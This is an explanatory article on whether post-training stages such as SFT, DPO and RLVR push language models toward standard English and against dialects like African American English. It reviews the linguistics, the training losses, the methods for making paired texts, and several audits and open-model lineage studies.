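# Does post-training bias language models against dialects and non-standard registers?

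## Dialects, standard languages and the stages of post-training

Chat models answer almost everyone in standard written language, including people who write to them in a dialect. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of raw text (pretraining), then turn it into an assistant that answers requests through a series of shorter stages (post-training). Either step could cause the default to standard language, as well as other disadvantages for dialect speakers, such as less accurate answers or unflattering guesses about the person writing.

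*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a message, written in both African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE), from someone who may no longer be able to pay for theatre tickets. In the AAE version, the tickets are for "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies", the boss says "the budget been canceled", and the writer asks whether "y'all have any tips". The SAE version is identical except that it uses "keeps", "has been" and "you". OLMo-2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered both in standard English. Partway through its post-training, it told the AAE writer to start by talking to the sister and the SAE writer to start by talking to the boss. That difference may be due to chance, because only one reply was sampled for each version.

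Few people would dispute that both writers should get equally good advice, and that the model should not attribute worse traits to either of them. It is much less clear whether the model should answer the AAE writer in AAE. Some speakers might find that natural and others mocking, and Kou and colleagues leave the decision to the speakers.

### What linguists mean by a dialect

Linguists use "dialect" as a descriptive term. In *Multi-VALUE*, a system that rewrites Standard American English (SAE) into other Englishes, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) define dialects as sets of "correlated features common across a group of speakers", rather than by social status or political power. They draw on eWAVE, an electronic atlas in which 87 linguists recorded 235 grammatical features across 75 varieties of English. Many features appear in several dialects, so dialects differ in which features occur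 together and how pervasive each one is.

Dialect features follow rules. For *VALUE*, an earlier system for AAE alone, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected such rules from field linguistics. AAE speakers can drop present-tense "is" and "are", as in "We better than before". They can also mark one negation twice, as standard Spanish does. "He don't have a camera" can become "He don't have no camera", but the rule applies only to indefinite objects, so "the camera" cannot become "no camera". "He been ate" means that he ate a long time ago, so AAE has a verbal marker for the distant past where SAE needs an adverbial phrase. Linguists reject the idea that a dialect is a faulty copy of the standard because mistakes would not have grammatical conditions or express distinctions that the standard's grammar lacks. Speakers also do not apply every rule every time. According to Ziems and colleagues,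 which features people use, and how often, depends on the setting.

Register is a different kind of variation, in which language changes to fit a situation, such as a formal report or a casual chat. It varies within a dialect, so AAE has formal and casual registers, as SAE does. The two are easy to confuse in practice. When the VALUE researchers asked AAE speakers in Atlanta to judge sentences, most of the disagreement was about what suited a given social setting rather than about grammar. The researchers had to add a separate scale for this, from "not very cool" to "cool". An experiment on dialect bias therefore needs casual SAE as a control, since a model that avoids casual language in general would also avoid much of what people write in dialect.

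The standard variety is the one that schools, publishers and governments treat as correct. A prestige variety is any variety with high social standing, which in English includes more than one national standard. Kou and colleagues use studies of people's attitudes to place British English at the top, Australian English in the middle, and African American English (AAE), Singlish, Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English among the stigmatised varieties. Ziems and colleagues put the number of AAE speakers at nearly 33 million. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) write "African American Language" for AAE and "White Mainstream English" for Standard American English (SAE), because "standard" makes the usage of white Americans sound neutral.

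Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is correct and that the others are errors. Kou and colleagues take the concept from two sociolinguists, citing James Milroy's 2001 work on the consequences of standardisation and Rosina Lippi-Green's *English with an Accent* (second edition, 2012). Mire and colleagues describe its racial form in the United States, where many listeners who do not speak AAE hear it as inferior or even obscene, and some still find fault with Black speakers who follow every norm of "appropriate" usage. The Atlanta speakers objected to the word "acceptability" in the researchers' questionnaire because it recalled a long history of outsiders telling them that their English was not proper, so the researchers asked instead whether the words "make sense". This ideology can reach a model through the texts people publish and the answers they mark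 as better. If it does, one would expect the model to pick up prestigious cues from a user, such as British spelling, and to ignore stigmatised grammar.

Accommodation theory, developed by the social psychologist Howard Giles and colleagues, describes how people adjust their speech to the person they are talking to. As Kou and colleagues summarize it, speakers converge (move toward the other person's way of speaking) to win approval, diverge to stress a difference, or keep their own variety. They tend to converge toward the variety with more status, and someone who can converge may choose not to. In 2004 the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed a less social mechanism, in which people reuse what they have just heard because it is fresh in their minds. This predicts that people converge toward all varieties equally. A model that has only been pretrained resembles this second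 account, since text that begins in AAE usually continues in AAE. Kou and colleagues measure convergence with a convergence ratio, the share of the difference between two paired requests that reappears between the replies.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. It has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. An assistant asked "What is the capital of France?" answers "Paris", but a base model may continue with further questions about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

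Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes most of that change. Developers collect requests with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request and $y$ is its example answer, both drawn from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such examples. The answer has $T$ tokens, where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the model, treated as a probability distribution over text, and $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. The loss falls as the model gives each token of the example answer a higher probability.

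The sum covers only the answer. As Lambert explains, developers normally mask the request, so the model does not learn to write what users write. A dataset could therefore contain thousands of requests in AAE and still teach the model only standard prose if every answer were standard. Where an example answer has "your sister, who keeps dragging you", training raises the probability of "keeps", which leaves less for "keep" and all other alternatives at that position.

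The next stage works with comparisons. Annotators, or other models standing in for them, see two answers to one request and pick the better. A reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a score, $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

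Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The score is a proxy for helpfulness or safety, so it can also reflect anything else that correlated with the annotators' choices, including the language variety an answer is written in.

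Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the penalised objective of reinforcement learning, for which the best possible model has a known form:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi^{*}$ is that best model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point and usually the SFT model. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift from the reference counts. $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It sums over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio on the left, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. That last term depends on the request alone.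 Two answers to the same request share it, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains, with the model in training in place of $\pi^{*}$, is the implicit reward:

$$\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

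The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ now holds triples of a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The loss falls when training raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference, by more than the rejected answer's. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of a standard reply and halved that of its AAE rendering. The implicit rewards are then about 0.07 and −0.07. Anyone with both checkpoints (the saved versions of the model before and after the stage) can compute these rewards for any pair of replies, and so see what a training step favoured even when the model's visible answers have not changed. Because of the cancelled term, only differences between replies to the same request can be clearly read as differences in reward, so the raw value for a reply to an AAE request is not comparable with the raw value for a reply to its SAE twin.

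The formula has no term for dialect. If both answers in a pair are in SAE, the pair does not directly compare the varieties, and a preference for SAE would have to develop indirectly, for instance because annotators like formal answers and formal answers tend to use standard grammar. DPO also often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one more than the chosen one. Lambert reports suggestions that the lost probability moves to kinds of text that appear in neither. The effect on dialect replies, which are rare among both chosen and rejected answers, is hard to predict from the loss alone.

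Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest of these stages. It replaces the learned reward model with what *OLMo-Detect* (2026) calls a "deterministic rule-based verifier", a program that checks whether an answer is right. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced it as the last step after SFT and preference tuning. Its training tasks are mathematics problems and instructions where a program can check compliance. A checker that looks only at the final number rewards a correct answer equally in AAE and SAE, so there is less reason to expect direct pressure toward the standard here than in stages that depend on someone's preferences.

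The sequence SFT, DPO, RLVR is now one of several post-training recipes. Lambert describes developers who train specialised models and then merge them by having a single model learn from all of them. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. Most evidence about single stages comes from open model families that follow the simpler order, because their developers publish the model after each stage.

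### Four kinds of bias, and what "introduces" means

The claim that post-training biases a model against dialects can mean at least four things, and each needs its own measurement.

| Possible bias | What a researcher compares | In the ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of the reply | Dialect features in the replies to the two requests | Does the AAE writer get any AAE back? |
| Variety that the training signal rewards | Scores, or changes in probability, for two renderings of one reply | Does "who keep dragging you" earn less than "who keeps dragging you"? |
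| Accuracy on dialect input | Results on two versions of one task | Is the advice equally sound? |
| Judgements about the speaker | What the model says about the two writers | Does the model guess a worse job for the AAE writer? |

These can occur in any combination. A model may answer everybody in SAE and still understand AAE perfectly well. It may write fluent AAE on request and still describe AAE speakers in insulting terms. Matched-guise probing tests for this by showing the model the same content in two varieties and asking about the writer. The training signal may also favour SAE without visibly changing the replies, if they were already entirely standard. Evidence for one row of the table is therefore weak evidence for the others.

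To say that a stage introduces a bias is to make a claim about change. It requires the same model before and after that stage, with the content of the test held fixed. For accuracy, write $S$ for the result on SAE texts and $D$ for the result on their dialect versions. The quantity of interest is

$$(S_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{after}}) - (S_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{before}})$$

A gap in a finished chatbot does not by itself show how post-training affected it. The base model may have had the same gap, which post-training preserved, or a wider one, which post-training narrowed.

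Even with scores for both dialects before and after post-training, whether post-training made things worse for AAE users can depend on the measure, so a study should choose its measure before seeing the results. Suppose a base model answers 60% of SAE questions and 50% of AAE questions correctly, and the post-trained model answers 80% and 68%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 12, but accuracy on AAE questions has risen by 18 points, and the ratio of AAE to SAE accuracy has risen from 83% to 85%.

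Base models are harder to test because they need some frame before they will answer. Kou and colleagues ran theirs in three frames: plain continuation of the user's text, the chat template (the fixed markers that separate turns in a tuned model's input), and a written-out transcript between a user and an assistant. The frame affects how much dialect a base model echoes, so a comparison that changes both the frame and the training stage can't separate their effects. Even a clean comparison between two published checkpoints shows only that something in the stage made the difference. To find out which part of the data was responsible, researchers have to rerun the stage with that part changed.

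### How researchers make paired texts

To hold content fixed, researchers need paired texts, which are two versions of one text in two varieties. They produce these using hand-written rules, human translators or another language model.

Rule-based systems parse a standard sentence and change it wherever a dialect rule applies. VALUE has rules for 11 features of AAE and a list of 1,988 word pairs extracted from tweets and filtered by hand. Multi-VALUE covers 189 of eWAVE's features across 50 English dialects. It always applies a feature if eWAVE lists it as obligatory, 60% of the time if the feature is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% of the time if it is rare. The great advantage of these systems is that researchers can keep the meaning the same, know exactly what changed, and switch on one feature at a time to see which causes problems.

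Speakers have checked the output, and single rules did fairly well. For VALUE, three AAE speakers judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs, and the majority accepted between 91% and 98% of the changes, depending on the rule. Unanimous approval was much rarer, as low as 58% for one construction, and some speakers disliked spellings that the researchers had taken from the linguistics literature, such as "dey" for "there are". Whole sentences do worse than single rules because errors add up. Only 66% of Multi-VALUE's Indian English transformations passed, against 83% for Chicano English, which differs less from SAE. Coverage is also uneven, with only one speaker of urban African American English among Multi-VALUE's 72 annotators.

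The most likely distortion is that synthetic text contains too many dialect features. VALUE adds AAE features at what its paper calls "extremely high concentration", and Multi-VALUE can also add more features than people naturally use. On a question-answering test, the older language model BERT scored 6.4 points lower in synthetic Indian English and 4.9 points lower in a version that speakers had corrected. The synthetic text therefore modestly overstated the drop, but the corrected version was itself an edit of the synthetic one, so text that Indian speakers composed from scratch might differ more. Multi-VALUE also leaves out vocabulary, for which no comparable catalogue of rules exists. Kou and colleagues built their requests with Multi-VALUE's rules, added their own word lists, and did not have the results rated for naturalness. Mire and colleagues used VALUE and then PhonATe, a tool that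 respells words to reflect pronunciation. Raters had given PhonATe's output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. If a reward model gives such text a lower score, part of the penalty may be for sounding unnatural.

Human translation instead starts with what dialect speakers wrote or said. Mire and colleagues combined 2,019 AAE tweets and their standard translations with 346 further pairs from online writing and transcribed speech. The dialect text is authentic, which rule-generated text cannot be. But the translators' choices are harder to check than a set of rules, because a person who turns a tweet into SAE may also tidy its punctuation, soften its tone or replace slang that has no exact equivalent. Tweets are also not requests to an assistant, so Mire and colleagues had to score them as answers to an empty prompt, and they list the unknown effect of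 this as a limitation.

The third method is to have a language model write the dialect text. *EnDive* (2025), a benchmark in five dialects, gave GPT-4o three example translations per dialect from eWAVE and had it rewrite standard test questions. This is cheap, and the text can flow better than rule output. But three examples show little of a dialect, and VALUE avoided automatic style transfer because such systems often fail to separate style from content and so change the meaning. The method is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4o is itself post-trained and the benchmark is meant to test how post-trained models handle dialect. If GPT-4o writes a caricature of AAE, another model's poor results on that text are weak evidence of how it would handle the AAE of real users.

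The three methods have different flaws, so a result that holds across them deserves more trust. Kou and colleagues repeated part of their study on 225 AAE tweets with human translations and on 1,000 items from *EnDive*. One problem with the tweets was that models refused to respond to many of them. One seven-billion-parameter model refused 17% of the SAE translations and 12% of the AAE originals, a difference that could come from the dialect or from other changes the translators made.

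## How chatbots answer people who write in a dialect

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, framed this question in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024). They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 messages written by native speakers of ten varieties of English. Two were standard varieties, SAE and Standard British English. The other eight were AAE and the Englishes of India, Ireland, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria, Scotland and Singapore. Both models are now several generations old, but Kou and colleagues (2026) found that five newer chatbots also reply to AAE almost entirely in standard English.

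### How much of the dialect survived

The researchers took about 50 messages per variety from existing collections of letters, tweets, text messages and Reddit posts, all on everyday subjects. They told GPT-3.5 that it had received each message and should write back. For each variety, they chose ten features that linguists describe as distinctive, such as the missing "are" in AAE's "You cool". Two team members then counted these features in the messages and replies. Their counts agreed almost perfectly, and the table shows the averages.

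| Variety | Type of message | Features in messages | Features in replies | Retention | American spelling, messages → replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Reddit posts | 295 | 230 | 78% | 47% → 52% |
| Standard British | Reddit posts | 291 | 210 | 72% | 4% → 33% |
| Indian | Letters | 73 | 12 | 16% | 0% → 36% |
| Nigerian | Letters | 44 | 5.5 | 13% | 2% → 45% |
| Kenyan | Letters | 90 | 9 | 10% | 4% → 38% |
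| Irish | Letters | 26 | 1 | 4% | 1% → 27% |
| AAE | Tweets | 63 | 2 | 3% | 2% → 11% |
| Scottish | Letters | 37 | 1 | 3% | 0% → 26% |
| Singaporean | Text messages | 40 | 1 | 3% | 1% → 14% |
| Jamaican | Letters | 51 | 1 | 2% | 1% → 23% |

The 78% for SAE and the result for British English show that GPT-3.5 wrote standard English, but they are little evidence of whether it adapted to the user. The ten SAE features include the verb "be" where SAE requires it and the "-s" in "he swims", which any standard English reply contains, whoever the user is. Eight of the nine British features that survived also belong to SAE.

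Vocabulary allows a fairer comparison. Distinctively British words such as "flat" fell from 32.5 in the messages to 16.5 in the replies, while distinctive AAE words fell from 16 to 2 and Scottish borrowings such as "Hogmanay" from 21.5 to 1. British English did better than the stigmatised varieties here, though perhaps partly because replies to Reddit posts about finding a flat are likely to mention flats. AAE grammar disappeared entirely, with "is" or "are" omitted 15.5 times in the messages and never in the replies. Much of the dialect that remained elsewhere was repeated from the user's message, as when a Kenyan letter mentioned "nyawa-choma" and the reply listed "nyama choma" among the writer's leisure activities. GPT-3.5 used a feature of the eight non-standard varieties only when the user's message already contained it.

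Among those eight varieties, retention rose with the population of the places where people speak them. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that larger populations produce more text for a model to learn from. That would make pretraining part of the explanation, but the evidence is weak. National population is a rough proxy for the amount of training text, and five of the eight retention rates are based on one or two surviving features. Small counts are hard to avoid with real writing. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) reports only 624 instances of its 108 cultural markers in 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles.

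Replies shifted toward American spelling for every variety, including British English despite its high status. Of the British messages, 45% had recognisably British spelling and 4% American. Of the replies to them, about 5% had British spelling and 33% American. For Indian English, British spelling fell from 59% of messages to 9% of replies. Pretraining may also account for some of this, since *Which English Do LLMs Prefer?* (2026) found a bias toward American over British English in pretraining data, in the way models split words into tokens, and in their output.

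### How native speakers rated the replies

In a second study, the Berkeley team recruited native speakers through Prolific, a paid-survey website, to rate replies from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. At least 11 people rated the replies to each variety. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, GPT-3.5's ordinary replies to the other eight scored 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension. These percentages compare average ratings, not the share of replies with each problem. For example, an average of 2.0 for demeaning content would be 25% worse than an average of 1.6.

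Ratings also varied by dialect. Speakers of Indian and Jamaican English gave the worst ratings for demeaning content, and AAE and Irish speakers gave the mildest. AAE was the only one of the eight dialects for which raters did not find the replies more stereotyping than replies to standard English. Raters found the replies to all eight dialects more condescending, but on average they also found them 10% more respectful, possibly because standard English itself sounds respectful.

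It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from dialect. The study did not use paired texts, so SAE speakers rated replies to Reddit posts about American cities while Indian English speakers rated replies to personal letters. The groups may also use a five-point scale differently. One question, about how far a reply reflected stereotypes about "the particular type of English" in the message, may have made little sense to people whose English is the default. Most participants lived in Europe or North America, including those rating replies to Nigerian or Singaporean English. Despite these weaknesses, the study used authentic messages and had speakers of each variety rate the replies, and few later experiments do both.

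As a remedy, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to "Match the sender's dialect, formality, and tone". Its replies then scored 9% higher for stereotyping and 6% lower for comprehension than its ordinary ones. GPT-4, which they tested only with this instruction, scored 10% higher for comprehension and 6% higher for both warmth and friendliness than GPT-3.5 with the same instruction, but also 18% higher for stereotyping. The gap between standard and non-standard varieties shrank under GPT-4 because stereotyping ratings rose by 39% for the standard varieties and by only 14% for the others, which suggests that GPT-4 may have been exaggerating the style of every message, standard or not.

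The raters' comments varied just as much. One Nigerian rater was glad that ChatGPT was "responding like people like me", while a Singaporean found the "super exaggerated Singlish" of one reply "slightly cringeworthy". An AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing AAE at all, so better imitation would not satisfy everyone.

The German broadcaster DW reports that Emma Harvey of Cornell University and colleagues found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, gave vague or incorrect answers to people writing in AAE. Typing errors could make the answers even worse, which suggests that part of the problem may be that Rufus handles any unexpected text poorly.

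### A test with back-translation

Unlike the Berkeley study, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares two versions of the same text. It covers six chat models with downloadable weights, from 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to translate AAE tweets into SAE and then back into AAE. This left 17,479 usable sets, each containing the original tweet and its two translations.

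The third version is there as a control. Each model had to label every text as positive, negative or neutral. If a model labels a tweet negative and its SAE version neutral, the dialect may have made the difference, or the translation may have changed the meaning. A change of meaning should often survive the trip back into AAE, and then the back-translated tweet would get a different label from the original as well. The researchers therefore kept only the posts where the two AAE versions received the same label, and asked how often the SAE version agreed with them:

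$$\text{cDGI} = P\big(y_{\text{AAE}} = y_{\text{SAE}} \;\big|\; y_{\text{AAE}} = y_{\text{back}}\big)$$

Here each $y$ is the label for one version of the post, and cDGI stands for conditional dialect group invariance. A score of 1 means that dialect never affects the label. The researchers also dropped back-translations that AAE speakers on their team found unnatural, since a version that had become closer to SAE would be a poor control.

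Scores ranged from 0.87 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.53 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, meaning the label changed with the dialect for 13% to 48% of the posts. Without the control, the range was 15% to 53%, so drift in translation seems to explain few of these changes.

However, the highest figures in that range probably reflect unstable labels more than dialect. The published scores imply that Llama gave a tweet and its back-translation the same label only about 50% of the time, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 only about 46%, though both texts were in AAE. Both models changed their labels about as often between two AAE versions as between AAE and SAE. The control can't correct for this, because if a model picked one of the three labels at random each time, its third pick would match its first only one time in three, even on posts where its first two picks matched.

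The other four models gave the two AAE versions of a post the same label 91% to 97% of the time, but gave the AAE and SAE versions the same label only 78% to 85% of the time. When the two AAE versions got the same label, the SAE version got a different one 13% to 21% of the time.

The translation could still change register as well as dialect. Gemini turned the end of one tweet, "bull ish bull ish n more bull ish", into "nonsense, nonsense, and more nonsense", which a reader might find milder. A comparison with casual SAE would have helped separate the effects of dialect and register. To check the translations, the researchers also ran a small sentiment classifier on the pairs. It labelled the two versions differently in 19% of pairs, and it labelled 4,440 of the SAE versions positive, compared with 3,392 of the AAE originals. The classifier had not had the training that produces a chat assistant,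 so differences of this size can arise without that training.

### Which continuation a model expects

The same audit also tested which variety the models rate as more likely to come next. The researchers split each pair of texts into an opening and a continuation. After "I was finna call you later," for example, the AAE version continues "but I hadda finish my homework first," and the SAE version has "had to" instead of "hadda." They measured the perplexity of each continuation, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

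The SAE continuation was more predictable for all six models, even after an AAE opening. The paper concludes that models "fail to adapt to AAE context", but the test does not quite show that. People spell AAE in many ways in tweets ("hadda", "Fone"), and each spelling is rarer than the standard one, so an AAE continuation may be hard to predict after any opening. A test of adaptation should measure how much more predictable an AAE opening makes it. The audit's overall bias score adds SAE's advantage after an AAE opening to its advantage after an SAE opening, so a model could adapt a good deal and still score badly. The bias score was highest for tweets with clause-level constructions, especially double negation such as "ain't nobody".

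The researchers also showed the models the opening of a tweet with both continuations and asked which was better. After AAE openings, Microsoft's Phi-4 picked SAE 60% of the time and the older Phi-3 did so 70% of the time. Gemma 3 picked AAE 63% of the time, and the DeepSeek model split evenly. These figures were sensitive to where the texts were cut, and a different cut point raised Phi-4's choice of AAE from 40% to 60%. The researchers attribute this to missing or repeated words at the join, which make the mismatched continuation ungrammatical. The "correcting" in the paper's title refers to such preferences between two ways of finishing a tweet, not to a model's edits to someone's writing.

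### Steering a model toward the user's dialect

The paper proposes a remedy that needs no further training. Each layer of a model represents every token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers fed each model 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE openings and recorded the activations at the last token. For each layer, they subtracted the SAE activations from the AAE ones and averaged the differences over all pairs, which gave a direction that points from SAE toward AAE.

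To decide where to use these directions, they added random noise to the model's input at the AAE words. Then they restored the undisturbed activations one layer at a time and noted which restorations did most to shift the model toward the AAE continuation. They kept the best four layers. When the model runs, the method adds the direction at each of them:

$$h'_l = h_l + \beta\, w_l\, \hat{v}_l$$

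Here $h_l$ represents the activations at layer $l$, $\hat{v}_l$ is the direction scaled to length one, and $w_l$ is larger for layers where restoration had more effect. The number $\beta$ sets the overall strength, which the researchers chose separately for each model.

On 2,000 new pairs, steering raised the share of AAE openings for which a model picked the AAE continuation by 18 to 24 percentage points. Extra fine-tuning on dialect-matched continuations raised it by 6 to 12 points. With steering, agreement between Phi-4's sentiment labels for AAE and SAE also rose from 74% to 86%. Accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed. The gains are easier to trust than the levels, because Gemma 3 picked AAE for only 43% of these openings before steering, compared with 63% in the main audit. Steering raised its share on the new pairs to 61%.

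Too much steering makes the models worse for people who write in Standard American English (SAE). At the highest strength, Phi-4 chose SAE continuations after SAE openings 68% of the time, down from 89% without steering. At the strength the researchers chose, that rate barely changed, although SAE continuations were still 19% less predictable for Phi-3 than before steering.

Three AAE speakers then compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 posts without knowing which was which. They thought the steered one matched the writer's dialect better in 73% of their judgements and the unsteered one in 10%. They flagged 5% of the steered continuations as exaggerated, against 35% of the unsteered ones. These results are encouraging, given that an instruction to imitate the user made stereotyping worse in the Berkeley study. But the raters belonged to the research team, and the models were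 finishing tweets, so it is still unclear whether a steered assistant would sound natural when it gives advice.

### Why finished products cannot show which stage is responsible

These audits cannot show when in training the default to standard English arose. GPT-3.5's base model might already have followed AAE tweets with replies in SAE, or it might have replied in AAE until SFT or preference training changed that. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require testing the earlier checkpoints, which OpenAI has not released.

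Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 does not isolate the effect of post-training, because the models may also differ in size and pretraining text. Results from a shopping assistant are even harder to interpret, because the company may have added hidden instructions and search results. Kou and colleagues point out that even comparing a base model with its finished chat version does not show which stage of post-training introduced a bias, because it combines the effects of SFT and preference training. That comparison would at least separate pretraining from post-training, which no audit of a closed model can do.

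*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six models that had all been through post-training, so it can't show whether post-training created the advantage they gave SAE after AAE openings. Meta also publishes the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the perplexity test suits a base model well because pretraining teaches models to continue text. If the base version gave SAE the same advantage, post-training could not have created it.

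## Replies traced through each training stage in ten open model families

Kou and colleagues studied ten lineages whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage of post-training. A lineage is a chain of checkpoints that starts from one base model. Six are OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Three are Tülu models from the same institute, and the last is Zephyr, which Hugging Face built on a base model from Mistral. All ten went through SFT and DPO, and seven also went through RLVR. The Tülu models start from Meta's Llama, whose base weights require permission to download, so Kou and colleagues traced those three only from SFT onward.

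The test consists of 287 first-person requests for advice, explanations, opinions, instructions, creative writing and small talk. Each request is written in SAE and six other varieties: British English, Australian English, AAE, Singlish, Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English. Two more versions, in casual and formal SAE, control for register. Every checkpoint answered every version six times.

### How the convergence ratio works

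For each dialect feature, a program counts the places where a text uses the dialect form and the places where it uses the standard form but could have used the dialect one. The density $D_v$ is the share of all these places that have the form from variety $v$. The convergence ratio then divides the difference between the replies by the difference between the requests:

$$\text{CR}_v = \frac{\overline{D_v}(\text{replies to } v) - \overline{D_v}(\text{replies to SAE})}{\overline{D_v}(\text{requests in } v) - \overline{D_v}(\text{requests in SAE})}$$

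The bars denote averages. In an invented example, the AAE requests use AAE forms in 50% of the possible places and their SAE twins use them in none. The replies to the AAE requests use these forms in 3% of the possible places, and the replies to the SAE twins in 1%. The ratio is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0) = 0.04, so 4% of the difference between the requests reappears between the replies. A ratio of 1 would mean that the replies differ as much as the requests do. For British spelling, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin, many replies have too few places where a feature could occur, so Kou and colleagues count features per 100 words instead.

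A model could score well by quoting the user, so the program ignores quotations and any run of four words that also appears in the request, such as "keep dragging me to". Removing this rule made little difference. In OLMo-2-7B after DPO, the ratio for British spelling rises from 0.058 to 0.066, and the ratio for AAE stays at 0.001.

The detectors are a more serious limitation. For AAE, they count only "ain't", "y'all", "finna" or "gon", double negation, and "done" for completed actions, as in "he done ate". They leave out two of the best-known features, the missing "is" or "are" and the missing "-s" in "she keep", because the programs for these falsely flagged more than half of the replies to SAE requests in the worst runs. The phrase "your sister, who keep dragging you" would therefore not be counted. The detectors probably miss little in chatbots' replies, since the Berkeley researchers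 who counted features by hand found that GPT-3.5 never dropped "is" or "are" in its replies to AAE. No similar hand count exists for the base models.

The remaining features still cause errors. A panel of at least five annotators with PhD-level training in related fields checked 14 detector hits in ordinary replies from post-trained models and confirmed six. It rejected all four double negations, a feature that made up 88% of the AAE hits after post-training. Subtracting the score for replies to the SAE twin removes most of this error, because false hits are about as common in those replies. With nearly 31,000 replies on each side, the detectors fired 146 times on one side and 121 times on the other. Still, a difference of a few thousandths in an AAE score means very little.

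### What each stage did to OLMo-2-7B

The table follows one lineage from start to finish. It has two columns for the base model because the result depends on whether the researchers prompted that model with the chat template or a written-out transcript.

| Request written in | Base, chat template | Base, transcript | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | 0.174 | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
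| Casual SAE | 0.413 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| AAE | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Singlish | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

British spelling gives the clearest result. The base model reproduced about 17% of the difference in spelling in either format (95% confidence interval 13.7% to 20.7%). SFT cut this to 12% and DPO to 6% (4.0% to 7.6%), and RLVR left it there. The intervals for the base model and the DPO checkpoint do not overlap. Post-training therefore made this model less responsive to a prestigious national standard, which does not fit the idea that it affects only stigmatised speech.

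The result for casual SAE depends on the format. Under the chat template, the base model reproduced 41% of the user's informality and the SFT model only 4%. But in the transcript format the base model reproduced only 2%, so SFT appears to have slightly increased that share. DPO then reduced it to almost nothing.

The base model produced very little AAE to begin with. It scored highest when it continued the user's text, and even then it reproduced only 2.2% of the difference in AAE features. By the end of SFT the figure had fallen to 0.1%, so later stages had almost nothing left to remove.

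Formal requests were the exception. After DPO, OLMo-2-7B still reproduced 14% of the difference between a formal request and the same request in ordinary SAE. Its replies still became more formal for formal users, but hardly more casual for casual ones.

### The other lineages and the deployed chatbots

The step from SFT to DPO is the cleanest comparison in the study because both checkpoints use the same chat template and differ by only one training stage. DPO lowered convergence to casual SAE in all ten lineages. It also lowered convergence to British spelling in nine, but barely changed it in OLMo-3.1-32B.

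| Convergence to British spelling | Base, transcript | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.166 | 0.078 | 0.059 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.179 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
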